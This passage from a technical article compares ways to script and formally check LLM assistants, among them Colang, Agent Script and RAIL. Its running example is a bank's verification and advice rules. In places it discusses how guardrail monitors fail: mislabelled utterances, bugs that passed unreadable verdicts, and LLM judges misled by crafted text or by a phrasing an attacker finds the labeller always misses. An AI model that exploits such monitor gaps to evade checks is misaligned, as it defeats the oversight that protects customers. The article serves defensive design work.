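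Rasa also has rules, which Gatti and colleagues describe as stricter patterns whose actions must take place once triggered. A rule can require the bot to respond to "asks for a person" with a transfer, which covers most of R3. Rules are less suitable for R1 because they prescribe what happens in a given situation but do not forbid an action everywhere else. For example, a rule that answers "asks for balance" with a request for identification does not stop a policy from choosing `say_balance` after some other utterance.

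As in VoiceXML, the safest place to test for verification is inside the action itself. In Rasa, a custom action such as fetching the balance is a Python class, so the developer writes the test in Python. (Rasa later added explicit flows for use with LLMs.)

### What a check of 291 chatbots found

In *A model-based solution for automated (Re-)engineering of task-oriented chatbots*, Pérez-Soler, Guerra and de Lara (2026) examined how well developers use these platforms. They collected 140 Dialogflow bots and 151 Rasa bots, mostly from GitHub, and translated them into Conga, a platform-independent design language. They then ran 20 general checks on each bot.

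The checks found issues in 93.8% of the bots. Only 15 of the Dialogflow bots and three of the Rasa bots had none. The issues were mostly minor, since all but three of the roughly 3,000 were warnings, such as an intent with fewer than three example phrases. The three errors were all in one bot, which contained text in languages it didn't declare. The bots were open-source projects, including templates and examples, so a bank's assistant would probably have been tested more carefully.

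Some of the warnings still matter to users. Pérez-Soler and colleagues warn that a bot with no fallback intent leaves users without a response when their words match no intent. Of the 151 Rasa bots, 122 had this problem, compared with only seven Dialogflow bots. The researchers attribute the difference to the platforms' defaults, since Dialogflow creates a fallback intent automatically and Rasa developers had to configure one. If they are right, changing Rasa's default would prevent more of these faults than a better checker would.

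Only 16 of the 140 Dialogflow bots contained loops, but four of those had at least one loop without an exit. The Rasa bots had no loops because the version studied, 1.10, did not support them.

Conga cannot interpret Python code, so it records each custom action in a Rasa bot as an "empty" action, which shows that something happens there but not what. Of the 151 Rasa bots, 128 had at least one such action, and one had 203. If the bank's developer deleted the verification test from the Python class that fetches the balance, the assistant would break R1, but its Conga model would not change. The Python code might also change the course of the conversation, which the model would not show either.

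This is a limit of Conga, and another tool might well be able to confirm a simple test at the top of a Python class. Conga's checks are quick because they inspect the structure of a design and don't explore the conversations it allows. Pérez-Soler and colleagues argue that Conga's branches, loops and stored parameters make it Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any computation. Structural checks still finish on every design, but they establish much less than the bank's rules require:

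| Rule | Closest check in Conga | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | A request to an outside service comes before any response that uses its result | Whether the request was a verification, and whether it succeeded |
| R2 | Every loop has a way out | How often the bot repeats a question before the user leaves the loop |
| R3 | Every intent appears in some conversation flow | Whether the flow for "asks for a person" ends in a transfer |
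| R4 | Example phrases use only parameters that their intent defines | Whether the bot speaks the right value |
| R5 | None | Everything |
| R6 | None | Everything |

Like R1, the closest check requires one event to come before another. Conga accepts additional checks, so the bank could write one that requires `verify` before `say_balance` in every flow. This would be a useful test of a Dialogflow bot's design, but it would show much less about a Rasa bot. Conga builds a Rasa bot's flows from its stories, so a pass would mean only that the bank had trained its assistant on good examples.

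## Colang and other scripting languages for LLM conversations

A Rasa policy can pick the wrong reply, but only from a list the developer wrote. An LLM can also write the reply itself, so a script for an LLM assistant has to specify which decisions the script controls and which are left to the model. A prompt alone gives the developer little control over these decisions. *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals* (Shrivastava, 2026) points out that a developer can tell an LLM to verify a customer before sharing order details, but can't guarantee that it will follow that order every time.

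Colang, a language from NVIDIA, is meant to provide firmer control. It is part of NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that sits between the user and the LLM and applies rails, which are scripted restrictions on what the application accepts, outputs or does.

### Example utterances and flows in Colang 1

Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, describe the first version. The developer writes example utterances, and each group of examples defines a canonical form, a short English phrase that stands for what the user means. Flows then chain these forms together. The bank could write R1 (no balance before verification) like this:

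```
define user ask balance
  "What's my balance?"
  "How much money do I have?"

define user give id
  "3 May 1984, 07700 900123"

define bot say balance
  "Your balance is $balance."

define flow balance
  user ask balance
  if not $verified
    bot ask id
    user give id
    $verified = execute verify_caller
  if $verified
    $balance = execute get_balance
    bot say balance
  else
    bot offer transfer
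```

The `execute` lines run Python functions that the bank supplies. A canonical form resembles an intent, but the LLM writes it using the developer's examples as a guide and may produce one that nobody defined. An intent classifier has to choose from a closed list.

Suppose a caller types "How much is in my account?"

1. The toolkit finds the stored examples closest in meaning to her question and puts them in a prompt. The LLM writes `ask balance`.
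2. This form matches the first line of the flow. `$verified` has no value yet, so the next step is `bot ask id`, and the LLM words the question.
3. She gives her details, and the LLM writes `give id`. The flow runs `verify_caller`, which reports a match.
4. The flow runs `get_balance`, and the assistant replies "Your balance is £412.50."

Another caller, whom the assistant hasn't verified, types "Can I cover £400 of rent on Friday?" This question is about the balance but looks nothing like the examples, so the LLM generates `ask about rent payment`. No flow starts with that form, so the LLM also chooses the next step. Rebedea and colleagues designed the toolkit to do this, so that a travel assistant with a flow for booking bus tickets, for instance, should be able to generate a similar one for flights. Here the LLM might generate `bot ask id`, or it might generate `bot confirm sufficient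 funds` and tell the caller that she'll have £12.50 left. The second reply breaks R1, even though every line of the balance flow is correct.

The figure will be correct if the bank has included the customer's record in the prompt to make the assistant more helpful. Otherwise, the figure may be made up.

Rebedea and colleagues measured how often the first step succeeds, using 231 banking questions that covered 77 intents. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced the right form for 77% of the questions, or 82% if forms with a similar meaning also counted. With only one stored example per form, its exact-match score fell to 50%. Another OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, scored 38% on exact matches and 73% with similar forms allowed, because it tended to reword the developer's phrases. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) also says that the toolkit's effectiveness depends closely on how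 well it retrieves similar examples. Current models would presumably do better than those of 2023, but in Colang 1 the LLM still chooses the next step when an utterance matches no flow.

The method also required three LLM calls in sequence, one each for the form, the next step and the reply, so an answer cost about three times as much and took about three times as long as a plain call.

### Events and competing flows in Colang 2

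Colang 2 treats everything that happens as an event with a name and parameters, such as an utterance with its transcript. NVIDIA's *Event Generation & Matching* explains that a `match` statement waits for an event that has the right name and matches every parameter the statement mentions. The statement can omit parameters or give a pattern instead of an exact value.

Many flows can wait at the same time. A script begins with a flow called `main`, which activates others, and an activated flow restarts whenever it ends. Scripts can contain loops, arithmetic and functions that return values, and Python actions can run in the background.

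Colang 2 also handles the question about rent differently. According to NVIDIA's *What's Changed*, the developer has to switch on the LLM explicitly with `activate llm continuation`. Without that line, an utterance that no flow matches gets no reply, which is poor service for the caller but means the assistant doesn't make up a balance.

Parallel flows bring a new problem, because two of them may react to the same utterance in different ways. Suppose a colleague writes a second balance flow for callers who have already been through verification, and forgets to include the test:

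```
flow careful balance
  user said "What's my balance?"
  bot say "What are your date of birth and phone number?"

flow quick balance
  global $balance
  user said "What's my balance?"
  bot say "Your balance is {$balance}."
```

According to NVIDIA's *Defining Flows*, when flows conflict like this, the one with the more specific match wins and the other fails. If the matches are equally specific, the software picks one at random. The two matches here are equally specific, so if the bank has already loaded the balance, chance decides whether the assistant breaks R1. If the odds are even, a tester who tries the question three times has a one-in-eight chance of missing the fault, while a program that follows both outcomes will find it immediately.

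The bank might make matters worse if it tried to make the careful flow safer by having it wait for `user said something`, which catches every phrasing. NVIDIA's *More on Flows* explains that a perfect match scores 1.0 and that each parameter the statement omits multiplies the score by 0.9. The careful flow would now score 0.9 and the quick flow 1.0, so anyone who typed exactly "What's my balance?" would hear the balance every time. The more general flow therefore loses unless the developer intervenes. She can lower the quick flow's priority, but she can't raise the careful flow's above 1.0. She could also stop the flows from competing by putting them in separate interaction loops, but then both would run, and the assistant would ask for identification while reading out the balance.

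The generation operator, written `...`, marks a part of the script for the LLM to produce during the conversation. The line `$birth_date = ..."the caller's date of birth"` is a sensible use, because the LLM only has to find a date in the caller's messages. But the developer can just as easily write `$verified = ..."whether the caller has proved who they are"`, which lets the LLM decide whether the caller is verified, and R1 was supposed to prevent that.

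Version 2 has been slow to replace version 1. According to the notes for release 0.9.0, reproduced in NewReleases' *github NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.9.0*, it was expected to leave beta and become the default in release 0.11.0. In August 2026, NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* still listed version 2 as beta and version 1 as the default. The notes for release 0.24.1, the current release in November 2026, mention no change.

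NVIDIA has built a second engine, IORails, that runs no dialogue flows. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* describes it as a faster way to check inputs, outputs and calls to outside programs. The toolkit's recommended setup selects it automatically if a configuration needs only these checks. IORails stores no state between turns, so its checks suit rules about single messages. For R1, another part of the bank's system would have to record whether the assistant had verified the caller.

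### What the toolkit checks before a conversation

NVIDIA's tool for converting scripts from the alpha of Colang 2 to the beta has an option that reports syntax errors. However, before release 0.24.0, the software's syntax check was lenient enough to accept arguments with an unbalanced closing bracket, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*.

Misspelt names can also go undetected. NVIDIA's *Development and Debugging* warns that if a script starts a flow that doesn't exist, nothing happens. The developer can activate a notification, but it appears only once a conversation reaches the faulty line. If a script misspells the name of the identity check that should run before it reads out the balance, the harm depends on the keyword. With `await`, the script would wait forever for the missing flow and never reach the balance. With `start`, it would carry on and read out the balance without the check,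 which breaks R1.

A short program could catch most of these mistakes by comparing the names a script uses with the names it defines. It would miss some because a script can also start a flow by sending an event that contains the flow's name, and the script can compute that name during the conversation. Turner had the same problem with computed event names in VoiceXML.

Other errors appear only during a conversation. If a script reads an attribute that doesn't exist, or the software can't interpret the LLM's output, the result is an error event. Usually no flow handles that event, and the assistant stays silent.

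A script can also be valid and still do the wrong thing. NVIDIA's *Flow control* includes a loop that should count from one to ten, but it runs only while the number is below ten, so the assistant stops at nine. A second version is meant to skip zero, but the assistant says "0" before it reaches the line that does the skipping. These mistakes are harmless in a tutorial, but the limit of three questions in R2 could easily lead to the same kind of mistake.

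Checks of the Colang file don't cover the Python functions either. In the 2023 toolkit, one function prompts an LLM to judge whether a reply is legal, ethical and harmless, and rejects the reply if the LLM's answer contains the letters "no". If the LLM answered "Yes, nothing here is harmful", the function would reject an acceptable reply because "nothing" contains "no".

That error at least blocks too much. The release notes for 0.24.0 describe two errors that let too much through. The toolkit had treated content-safety verdicts it couldn't read as passes, and its checking service had reported a pass for some requests in which the chosen rails could not run. NVIDIA fixed both. Ferrando's conditions for prevention rule out such faults because they require that the action be stopped if the monitor breaks down.

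### How much of Colang a model checker could cover

No procedure can check R1 for every Colang 2 script, because `while`, `if` and whole numbers are enough to simulate Minsky's two-counter machine. Two variables hold the counters, a third holds the number of the current instruction, and a single loop looks up and executes that instruction.

The bank's script needs none of this power. A model checker could handle a version of the language with these restrictions:

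- Each variable has a few possible values, such as true and false, or a count that stops at four.
- Every flow that the script starts has a fixed name, and no flow starts itself, directly or through others.
- Each user utterance enters the model as one of the defined forms or as "anything else".
- A Python action may return any result of the right type, and `...` may produce any value.
- If two flows tie, the search follows both.

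The balance flow waits in two places, once for the question and once for the caller's details. `$verified` has two values and R1's automaton has three states, so there are at most 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations.

Some features of parallel flows would complicate model checking. A developer can have a flow start a fresh copy of itself as soon as its first line matches. In NVIDIA's example, which answers "Hi" and then waits for "Bye", a user who says "Hi" ten times leaves ten copies waiting. The number of states has no limit unless the checker merges identical copies. NVIDIA warns that a flow may read a global variable before another flow has set it, so the model also has to reproduce the order in which flows are activated.

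The steps that the LLM improvises are harder to model. In Colang 1, an unrecognised utterance adds an edge from the current point to anything the LLM might write, including a balance. A checker has to report this as a possible violation, and it is a real one if the prompt contains the figure. Colang 1 flows are therefore harder to check than the bank's seven-node graph, even though NVIDIA's launch article for the toolkit suggests thinking of flows as a tree or graph of interactions. In Colang 2, the developer can leave the LLM switched off for unmatched utterances and use fixed wording for the replies, so the search covers everything the assistant can say.

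A program could also run a much simpler check, listing every line that assigns a value to `$verified` and confirming that each one sets it either to false or to the result of `verify_caller`. This would catch the line that leaves the decision to `...`, however complicated the rest of the script is.

### Gates in Salesforce's Agent Script

Agent Script, from the business software company Salesforce, leaves the LLM free to choose its next action but controls which actions it can choose from. Salesforce's *Agent Script Language Characteristics* distinguishes two kinds of instruction. Lines that follow an arrow run as code, and lines that follow a vertical bar go to the LLM as text. Each action can also have an `available when` condition. While the condition is false, the action does not appear in the list that the LLM receives, much as an action mask rules out a choice for a neural network.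 The bank could write:

```
get_balance: @actions.Get_Balance
    available when @variables.verified == True
    with customer_id=@variables.customer_id
```

The second line enforces R1. If only the verification action can set `customer_id`, the third line prevents a caller who verifies herself as Anna from getting Ben's balance, because the lookup uses the identity the bank confirmed, whatever name comes up in the conversation.

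In a guide for software architects, Salesforce tells designers never to let the LLM set a gate variable, because that brings back the unpredictability the gate was meant to remove. In the guide's bank transfer example, the transfer action stays hidden until code has checked the accounts, the amount, the limit and the available funds.

Salesforce's *Agent Script* makes the stronger claim that developers can check the invariants just by checking how the gates are wired, without calling a model. The gates are ordinary conditions, and a test can confirm when each one opens. But a rule can still fail because of the order in which actions happen, as Salesforce's own example shows.

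The example is an agent that handles returned goods, in three versions that leave progressively more to the LLM. The middle version should issue a return only for an eligible order. The return action has the right gate, but the action that records the order number has none, which allows this sequence:

1. The agent verifies the customer and records order A.
2. It looks up order A, which is eligible, and sets `return_eligible` to true.
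3. The customer mentions order B, and the LLM records that number instead.
4. The gate is still open, so the LLM can issue a return for order B.

Unless the code behind the return action repeats the check, the company has authorised a return for an order that nobody checked, even though each gate would pass a test on its own.

A model checker could find this sequence, but only with a sufficiently detailed model. If each of the script's seven variables is modeled only as true or false, or as empty or filled, there are 128 combinations. None of them reveals the fault, because the order number is "filled" both before and after the change. Adding a yes-or-no variable for whether the number has changed since the lookup raises the total to 256 and lets the checker find the fault.

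The most tightly scripted version avoids the problem by locking the order number once the lookup succeeds. But if a customer names one of her orders by mistake and is told it isn't eligible, she can't name another, and all five actions are unavailable. A search for dead ends, like the one for the bank's dialogue graph, would find this.

Salesforce compiles each script into a graph before any conversation begins, so such searches look practical. In April 2026 the company published the language's specification, compiler and other development tools, but not the software that runs the agents. *busbar-sf-agentscript 0.0.2*, a third-party tool documented on Docs.rs, can already validate scripts and export their graphs.

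### Rasa's flows, Genie Worksheets and RAIL

Rasa's newer flows use the LLM more narrowly, to translate what the user says into commands from a short list, such as starting a flow, filling in a value or cancelling. Ordinary software then runs the flow step by step. If the LLM misunderstands the user, the wrong flow may start, but its steps still run in the order the developer wrote them.

Genie Worksheets, from Stanford University, replace the flow with a form. The developer lists the fields, their types and the conditions under which each one applies. The LLM turns the user's words into entries and database queries, and a fixed algorithm decides what the assistant does next. This is close to VoiceXML, with an LLM in place of the grammar. Because the designer doesn't have to list everything a caller might say, a checker can't rely on having that list.

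RAIL, an XML format from Guardrails AI, applies to one output at a time. The developer specifies the output's structure, the type of each field and the tests it must pass, and what to do if a test fails, such as asking the LLM again. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* notes that developers can add classifiers for qualities such as toxicity. Because RAIL does not describe the order of events, it cannot express R1 without a program that tracks the conversation.

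| Language | What the LLM decides | What a check before launch can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Colang 1 | What each utterance means, and the next step if no flow applies | The order of steps inside each flow |
| Colang 2 | Anything marked `...`, and replies to unmatched utterances if the developer allows them | Every step, if the script stays within the restricted version and uses fixed replies |
| Agent Script | Which available action to take, and what to say | The possible orders of actions |
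| Rasa's flows | Which command an utterance amounts to | The order of steps in each flow |
| Genie Worksheets | Which entries and queries an utterance amounts to | The order of questions and actions |
| RAIL | The content of the output | The required structure, but no order of events |

### The six rules in an LLM script

As in VoiceXML and Rasa's older bots, the safest place to enforce R1 is inside the function that fetches the balance. With an LLM, the bank also has to keep the balance out of the prompt until the caller is verified. A gate in Agent Script, or a fixed flow in Rasa, adds a second safeguard that a program can check, though neither stops an LLM from making up a balance.

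R2 allows the same question at most three times in a row. A script can enforce this if the question is a fixed step with a counter. It cannot count questions that the LLM phrases itself unless something labels them as the same question. The counter must also increase only once each time the question is asked. Agent Script has a block of code that runs before the LLM and again after every action, so it runs twice in a turn with one action. A counter in that block would reach three during the second such turn, and the assistant would give up after asking only twice.

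For R3 (a transfer after every request for a human), the developer can write a flow that leads from the request straight to the transfer. In Colang 2, this flow should have its own interaction loop so that a more specific flow can't override it. In Salesforce's returns example, two of the three versions offer no transfer at all. The third offers one at any time but relies on a written instruction to the LLM to use it, so a check can show that a transfer is always possible but not that it will follow a request. Salesforce recommends putting fixed moves between parts of an agent in a block that runs after the LLM has finished. But the software skips that block if the LLM shows the user the output of an action marked as displayable, so a transfer placed there would not happen.

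R4 requires the spoken balance to equal the balance the database last returned. A fixed sentence such as "Your balance is {$balance}" guarantees this if no other code changes the variable. If the LLM words the sentence, it may change the number even when the script supplied the right one. The fact-checking rail in the 2023 toolkit asks an LLM whether the evidence supports a reply, and it was right about 80% of the time on a test with equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers. For a single figure, ordinary code that compares the two numbers would be far more reliable, and RAIL has a natural place for such a check.

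Wherever the LLM writes the replies, something must judge whether they comply with R5, the ban on investment advice. Rebedea and colleagues tested a comparable arrangement for harmful content, in which an LLM checks both the user's message and the reply, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Without these checks, gpt-3.5-turbo refused 93% of the harmful requests. With them, the system blocked about 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. For text-davinci-003, the share of harmful requests blocked rose from 24% to 97%, and the system also blocked 5% of the harmless ones. This is good evidence that the checks help, especially with a weak model. The test was demanding because it used the harmful requests that human raters had scored as most successful at drawing inappropriate replies from language models. But it did not measure how well an LLM recognises investment advice,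 which can look like ordinary help with an account. The researchers also advise against relying on the toolkit alone for safety.

R6 requires equal treatment of callers who differ only in name, but a name in the prompt may affect the LLM's responses. The first sample agent in Salesforce's *Agent Script* inserts the customer's name into the prompt as soon as it has verified her. A program can list every line of the script that does this, and the bank can delete those lines. To keep names from reaching the LLM, the bank would also have to remove them from callers' messages and from the database records the LLM receives.

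## Labelling utterances so that formal rules can apply to them

The formula for R5 (no investment advice), `G ¬advice`, depends on a separate labeller to label the right utterances `advice`. R1 depends in the same way on the label `say_balance`, and R3 on `ask_human`. If the assistant recommends shares and the labeller misses it, the checker does not report the recommendation as a violation.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) states this assumption openly. In its method, TRAC, an LLM labels each step of a system's behaviour and a program checks temporal-logic rules on the labels. One experiment, which measures how well LLMs judge such rules without help, leaves TRAC out because, "assuming the labels are correct, it makes no mistakes". The same is true of any correctly built checker, so its accuracy in practice depends on how often the labels are right.

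### Where labels come from

In a dialogue graph or a VoiceXML script, only the caller's words need interpreting, because the designer wrote the assistant's prompts and can name each one. When an LLM writes the assistant's replies, they need labels too, and R1, R2, R4 and R5 all concern what the assistant says.

| Labeller | Who decides which labels exist | What happens to unexpected wording |
|---|---|---|
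| Speech grammar | The developer, who also lists the phrases for each label | It gets no label |
| Intent classifier | The developer, who gives example phrases for each label | It gets the nearest intent or a fallback |
| LLM choosing a canonical form | The developer, but the LLM can add more | It may get a new form that no rule mentions |
| LLM judge | Whoever writes the judge's question | The judge answers the question anyway |

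Suppose a caller asks, "Should I put my savings in an index fund?" and the assistant replies, "Many customers your age do." This reply amounts to advice only because of the question before it, and nobody could list in advance every reply that amounts to advice. A judge that sees both turns can take the question into account. But of the labellers in the table, only a grammar lets someone read, before launch, exactly which phrases receive which label. Replacing the grammar with an LLM lets callers speak freely, but the part of the system that nobody can check in advance then moves from the script to the labeller.

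### Recorded facts and judgements of meaning

Some labels need no interpretation. When an assistant calls `get_balance`, the software can record the program's name, the arguments and the result. AWS's *Temporal policies*, a feature of Amazon's platform for running agents, uses such records. Each condition in a policy matches an earlier event by its action, who took it, and the action's input or output fields.

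*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* applies the distinction strictly to consent. In its example, a customer of an online shop writes, "I already consented to marketing yesterday," and asks the assistant to sign her up. The monitor treats this as text and blocks the marketing email, because only the shop's opt-in mechanism can record consent. An LLM judging consent from the conversation might have accepted her claim.

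A recorded fact can contain a judgement. If an LLM calls `refund(reason="faulty")`, the log proves that the LLM wrote "faulty", but not that the product was faulty. A rule that allows refunds only for faulty goods would depend on how the LLM understood the customer's story, even though the checker reads only recorded fields.

The bank's rules draw on both kinds of label:

| Rule | Recorded facts | Judgements of meaning |
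|---|---|---|
| R1 | Whom the bank verified, and when | Whether a reply reveals the balance |
| R2 | Repeats of a scripted question | Whether two questions in the LLM's own words are the same |
| R3 | The transfer, or a press of the 0 key | Whether the caller asked for a human |
| R4 | The figure the database returned | The figure the reply conveys |
| R5 | None | Whether a reply gives investment advice |
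| R6 | The names on record, and any difference in wording | Whether two differently worded replies treat the callers alike |

A designer can sometimes rewrite a rule so that checking it takes no judgement. R1 no longer needs a labeller if the bank forbids calling `get_balance` before `verify(match)`, instead of forbidding the assistant to state the balance before then. The new rule is narrower because it doesn't cover a balance that the LLM makes up. For R4, code that compares figures can handle "£412.50", but it can't interpret "a bit over four hundred" or "enough for your rent". The bank could require the assistant to give balances only as exact figures, but it would then need a way to detect replies that don't. R5 can't be rewritten in this way as long as the LLM words its own replies.

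### How labelling errors add up

Suppose a labeller for R5 wrongly flags 1% of the turns that contain no advice, and its errors are independent. The chance of no false alarms in 30 such turns is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so about 26% of 30-turn conversations without advice contain at least one. Missed violations accumulate in the same way. If the labeller misses 2% of violations, the chance that it catches all the violations in a conversation with five is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so it misses at least one in about 10% of such conversations.

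These rates can overwhelm the people who review the alarms. If the bank handles 10,000 calls a day, each 30 turns long, and ten of those calls each contain one piece of investment advice, the monitor will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 2,600 other calls. Limiting false alarms to 1% of calls would require a labeller that wrongly flags only about one turn in 3,000.

Real errors are seldom independent. A labeller that mistakes every mention of savings accounts for advice will make many errors in a few calls and none in the rest. With an error rate of 1% per turn, the share of 30-turn calls with a false alarm can be as low as 1%, if the errors all fall in the same calls, or as high as 30%, if no call contains more than one. The 26% figure is therefore near the top of the range. The 10% figure for missed violations is also near the top of its range, which runs from 2% to 10%.

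Dependent errors are a bigger problem when the bank tries to reduce them. A majority vote among three labellers with independent errors would cut the error rate from 1% of turns to 0.03%, and fewer than 1% of calls would contain a false alarm. Asking the same LLM three times about the same sentence would probably help much less, because it would tend to make the same mistake each time.

The effect of an error also depends on the rule. A reply wrongly labelled `say_balance` causes a false alarm under R1 only if it comes before verification. If the assistant speaks four times before verification, the same 1% error rate gives a false alarm in about 4% of calls. To detect a breach of R2, the monitor has to recognise four repetitions in a row. If it misses 2% of repetitions, independently, it misses about 8% of breaches. The worst error for the bank would be a false `verify(match)`, because the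 monitor would then accept every balance for the rest of the call.

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* tests how a monitor copes with faulty labels. Its data protection rules depend on which kinds of personal data each event contains, such as an email address or a date of birth, and a pattern-matching program supplies those labels. The researchers hid a random share of the labels from the monitor and counted how many real violations it then missed. For an agent that opens bank accounts, the results were:

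| Labels hidden | Missed: no consent | Missed: unnecessary data | Missed: disclosure after erasure | Missed: undeclared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 25% | 24% | 33% | 0% |
| 50% | 53% | 45% | 60% | 0% |

The last column stays at zero because the rule about purposes depends on a different label, which the test did not change. When the researchers instead added false labels at a rate of 10%, the monitor raised false alarms in 16% of harmless conversations with a shopping agent but in none with the bank agent, presumably because opening an account legitimately requires most kinds of personal data.

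The rules caused no errors in these tests. The researchers wrote them in three languages, and the Python version agreed with the second version on all 400 traces they compared and with the third on all 720. They conclude that labelling errors are the main way the monitor can fail. Their test may understate the problem because it hid labels at random, whereas an attacker who finds a phrasing that the labeller always misses can use it every time.

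### From "out of reach" to TemporalGuard

Viviana Mascardi's group at the University of Genoa, which later helped to build RV4Chatbot, considered monitoring natural conversation in *Engineering Reliable Interactions in the Reality-Artificiality Continuum* (Ancona, Bassano et al., 2020). The paper describes a hypothetical artificial companion for a very polite user called Alice. The companion expects her to return every greeting and to say thank you after every completed task. If she doesn't, something may be wrong with her mood, and the companion might change how it talks to her.

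The rule is easy to write in the group's monitoring language, which can already require one event to follow another. But Alice can thank the companion in many different ways, and a "sophisticated" language-processing component would have to tag each one correctly during the conversation. Ancona and colleagues judged that this kind of monitoring was "out of reach" at the time. They thought a possible first step was to use the categories that chatbot languages already had, such as the intents in IBM's Watson Assistant. Four years later, RV4Chatbot did this by attaching monitors to chatbots that use intents.

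LLMs can label utterances without a list of samples for every category. In *Temporal guardrails for LLM conversations* (2026), Cohen, Havelund and colleagues introduced TemporalGuard, a system that monitors conversations with LLMs. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues write that TemporalGuard treats the conversation as a trace, converts each message into propositions, and checks safety rules written in past-time temporal logic. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a related checker for agents' plans, TemporalGuard enforces these rules on the conversation up to the current point.

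In this kind of logic R1 becomes:

`G (say_balance → O verify(match))`

Here `O` ("once") means now or at some earlier point. The monitor can check at each message whether the assistant has broken the rule, and it needs to store only whether a match has occurred. Only the version of R3 with a deadline fits this approach.

If the bank monitored R1 in this way, it would take `verify(match)` from its own records and use an LLM only to decide whether a reply reveals the balance. For Alice, an LLM would have to recognise both the greetings and the thanks. Current models can do this well enough to make such a monitor practical, so the 2020 judgement no longer holds in practice, but the reason behind it remains, because the monitor still depends on correct tags. Ferrando, in *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), likewise values LLMs for recognising patterns in data but warns that they make errors and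 offer no formal guarantees.

### How reliably LLM judges apply written policies

The data protection study also used an LLM as a judge. It gave OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini the text of the relevant GDPR articles and asked it to label conversations with unmonitored agents. The model agreed with a fixed decision procedure on 88% of 251 violations and reported a violation in 4% of harmless conversations. If the fixed procedure was always right, the judge missed 12% of violations. At that rate, and with independent errors, a judge would miss at least one violation in 47% of conversations that contain five.

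Agreement varied widely between rules. It was 100% on disclosures after a customer had asked for erasure, 99% on unnecessary data, 91% on undeclared purposes and only 71% on consent. The researchers attribute the low figure to real ambiguity about when using a support channel for another purpose requires consent. gpt-4o-mini is small and now old, and a stronger model would presumably make fewer plain mistakes, but it could not resolve an ambiguity in the policy. The bank would face the same difficulty with R5. Two careful employees might disagree about whether "index funds usually have lower fees" is advice, and until the bank decides, nobody can say whether a labeller labelled that sentence correctly.

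In the flight-booking test by Mishra and colleagues, the LLM judge reported violations in 77% of cases and the human reviewers in 20%, which suggests a much higher rate of false alarms. If the humans were right, the judge wrongly flagged at least 57 of every 80 compliant cases, or 71%. This result and the 4% above differ too much to support any general error rate for LLM judges. The two tests used different policies, models and instructions.

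Judges also have trouble with the order of events. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* tested current models on artificial traces, varying one factor at a time. The models' accuracy fell as the relevant events moved further apart, as the number of rules grew, and as each step contained more propositions. A bank could therefore ask an LLM about each reply separately, "Does this reveal the balance?", and check the order with an automaton, which doesn't lose accuracy over long calls. The LLM would still need the preceding turns whenever the meaning of a reply depends on them, but the bank should not give it the whole call and ask whether the assistant broke R1.

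An attacker may also try to deceive the judge. *CaMeLoT* cites work showing that LLM judges are vulnerable to text optimised to mislead them. An error rate measured on ordinary callers is weak evidence of the rate for callers who are trying to cause errors.

### Whether a proof over unreliable labels is worth having

A critic could say that formal rules make matters worse, because they make an LLM's guesses look proven. A report that "R5 holds on all 10,000 calls" means only that the labeller never output `advice`, but a manager who reads it might reasonably stop looking for violations.

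The usual reply is that this division of labour confines the uncertainty to one component, which the bank can measure. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) divides the work further by splitting each clause of a written policy into parts about where data and actions may reside, about order and timing, and about the meaning of text. A separate monitor checks each part, and the combined verdict includes a record of where it came from. Suppose a bank's policy allows the assistant to send a statement only to a server in Britain, only after verification, and only without investment advice. If the system reports a violation, a reviewer can see whether the finding is based on a server's location, which she can establish from the records, or on an LLM's reading of a sentence, which she should check herself.

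Measuring how often a labeller misses violations is hard because violations are rare. To be 95% confident that its labeller misses fewer than 2% of them, a bank would need to test it on about 150 genuine examples, and the labeller would have to catch them all. If one call in 1,000 contains prohibited investment advice, the bank would have to read about 150,000 randomly chosen calls to find that many. Staff could write the examples themselves, but invented advice may be easier to recognise than advice given in real conversations. The bank would also have to repeat the measurement whenever it changed the model or the instructions.

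Good measurements of the label errors give an upper limit on how often the whole system overlooks a breach. A monitor can overlook a breach only if at least one of the labels it needs is wrong, so the chance of overlooking it is at most the sum of the error rates for those labels, whether or not the errors are independent. For R1, if the verification record is reliable and the labeller misses 2% of the replies that reveal a balance, the monitor overlooks at most 2% of breaches. A proof about the rules doesn't include this calculation, so somebody has to do it separately. Kekatos and colleagues list the same gap among the open problems in fact-checking, where existing certificates cover single components rather than the whole chain from claim to verdict.

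The monitor can also report that a result is uncertain. Wang, Ayoub and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty*, study devices that record what happened but not exactly when. Their checker has a third verdict for cases in which the recording doesn't settle whether a rule held. A bank could treat uncertain labels similarly, leaving R1 undecided when a reply might reveal the balance. The monitor could then hold the reply back until it has confirmed the caller's identity, which delays her by a few seconds. For R5 it would have to withhold or rewrite every uncertain reply, including many that would have been helpful.

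The critic is right that the report should give the labeller's error rates next to the verdict. But without the formal rule, the bank would have to trust an LLM to judge both the meaning of events and their order, and LLMs are measurably worse at judging order. The value of the formal part therefore depends on how much of the rule it covers. In R1, it handles the order of events and the identity of the customer, so the labeller has only one narrow question to answer. In R5, it adds almost nothing, because `G ¬advice` just repeats the labeller's verdict on each reply.

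## Separate rule languages that check or block an agent's actions

Once an agent's steps carry labels, a separate program can check them against rules. The bank would write R1 (no balance before verification) once, in a rule language, and the rule would apply regardless of which flow, prompt or model produced the conversation. Several rule languages now exist for chatbots and LLM agents. They differ in what a rule can refer to and in how much anyone can learn about the rules before launch.

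### What a monitor can enforce by blocking

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only stop a system can enforce only safety rules. Such a monitor must decide whether to stop the system based on the steps so far and the step the system proposes next. If a rule is not a safety rule, some run breaks it even though, at every step, the run could still have continued in a way that obeyed it. The monitor must either stop that run, which may cut off an acceptable conversation, or let it continue and fail to prevent the violation.

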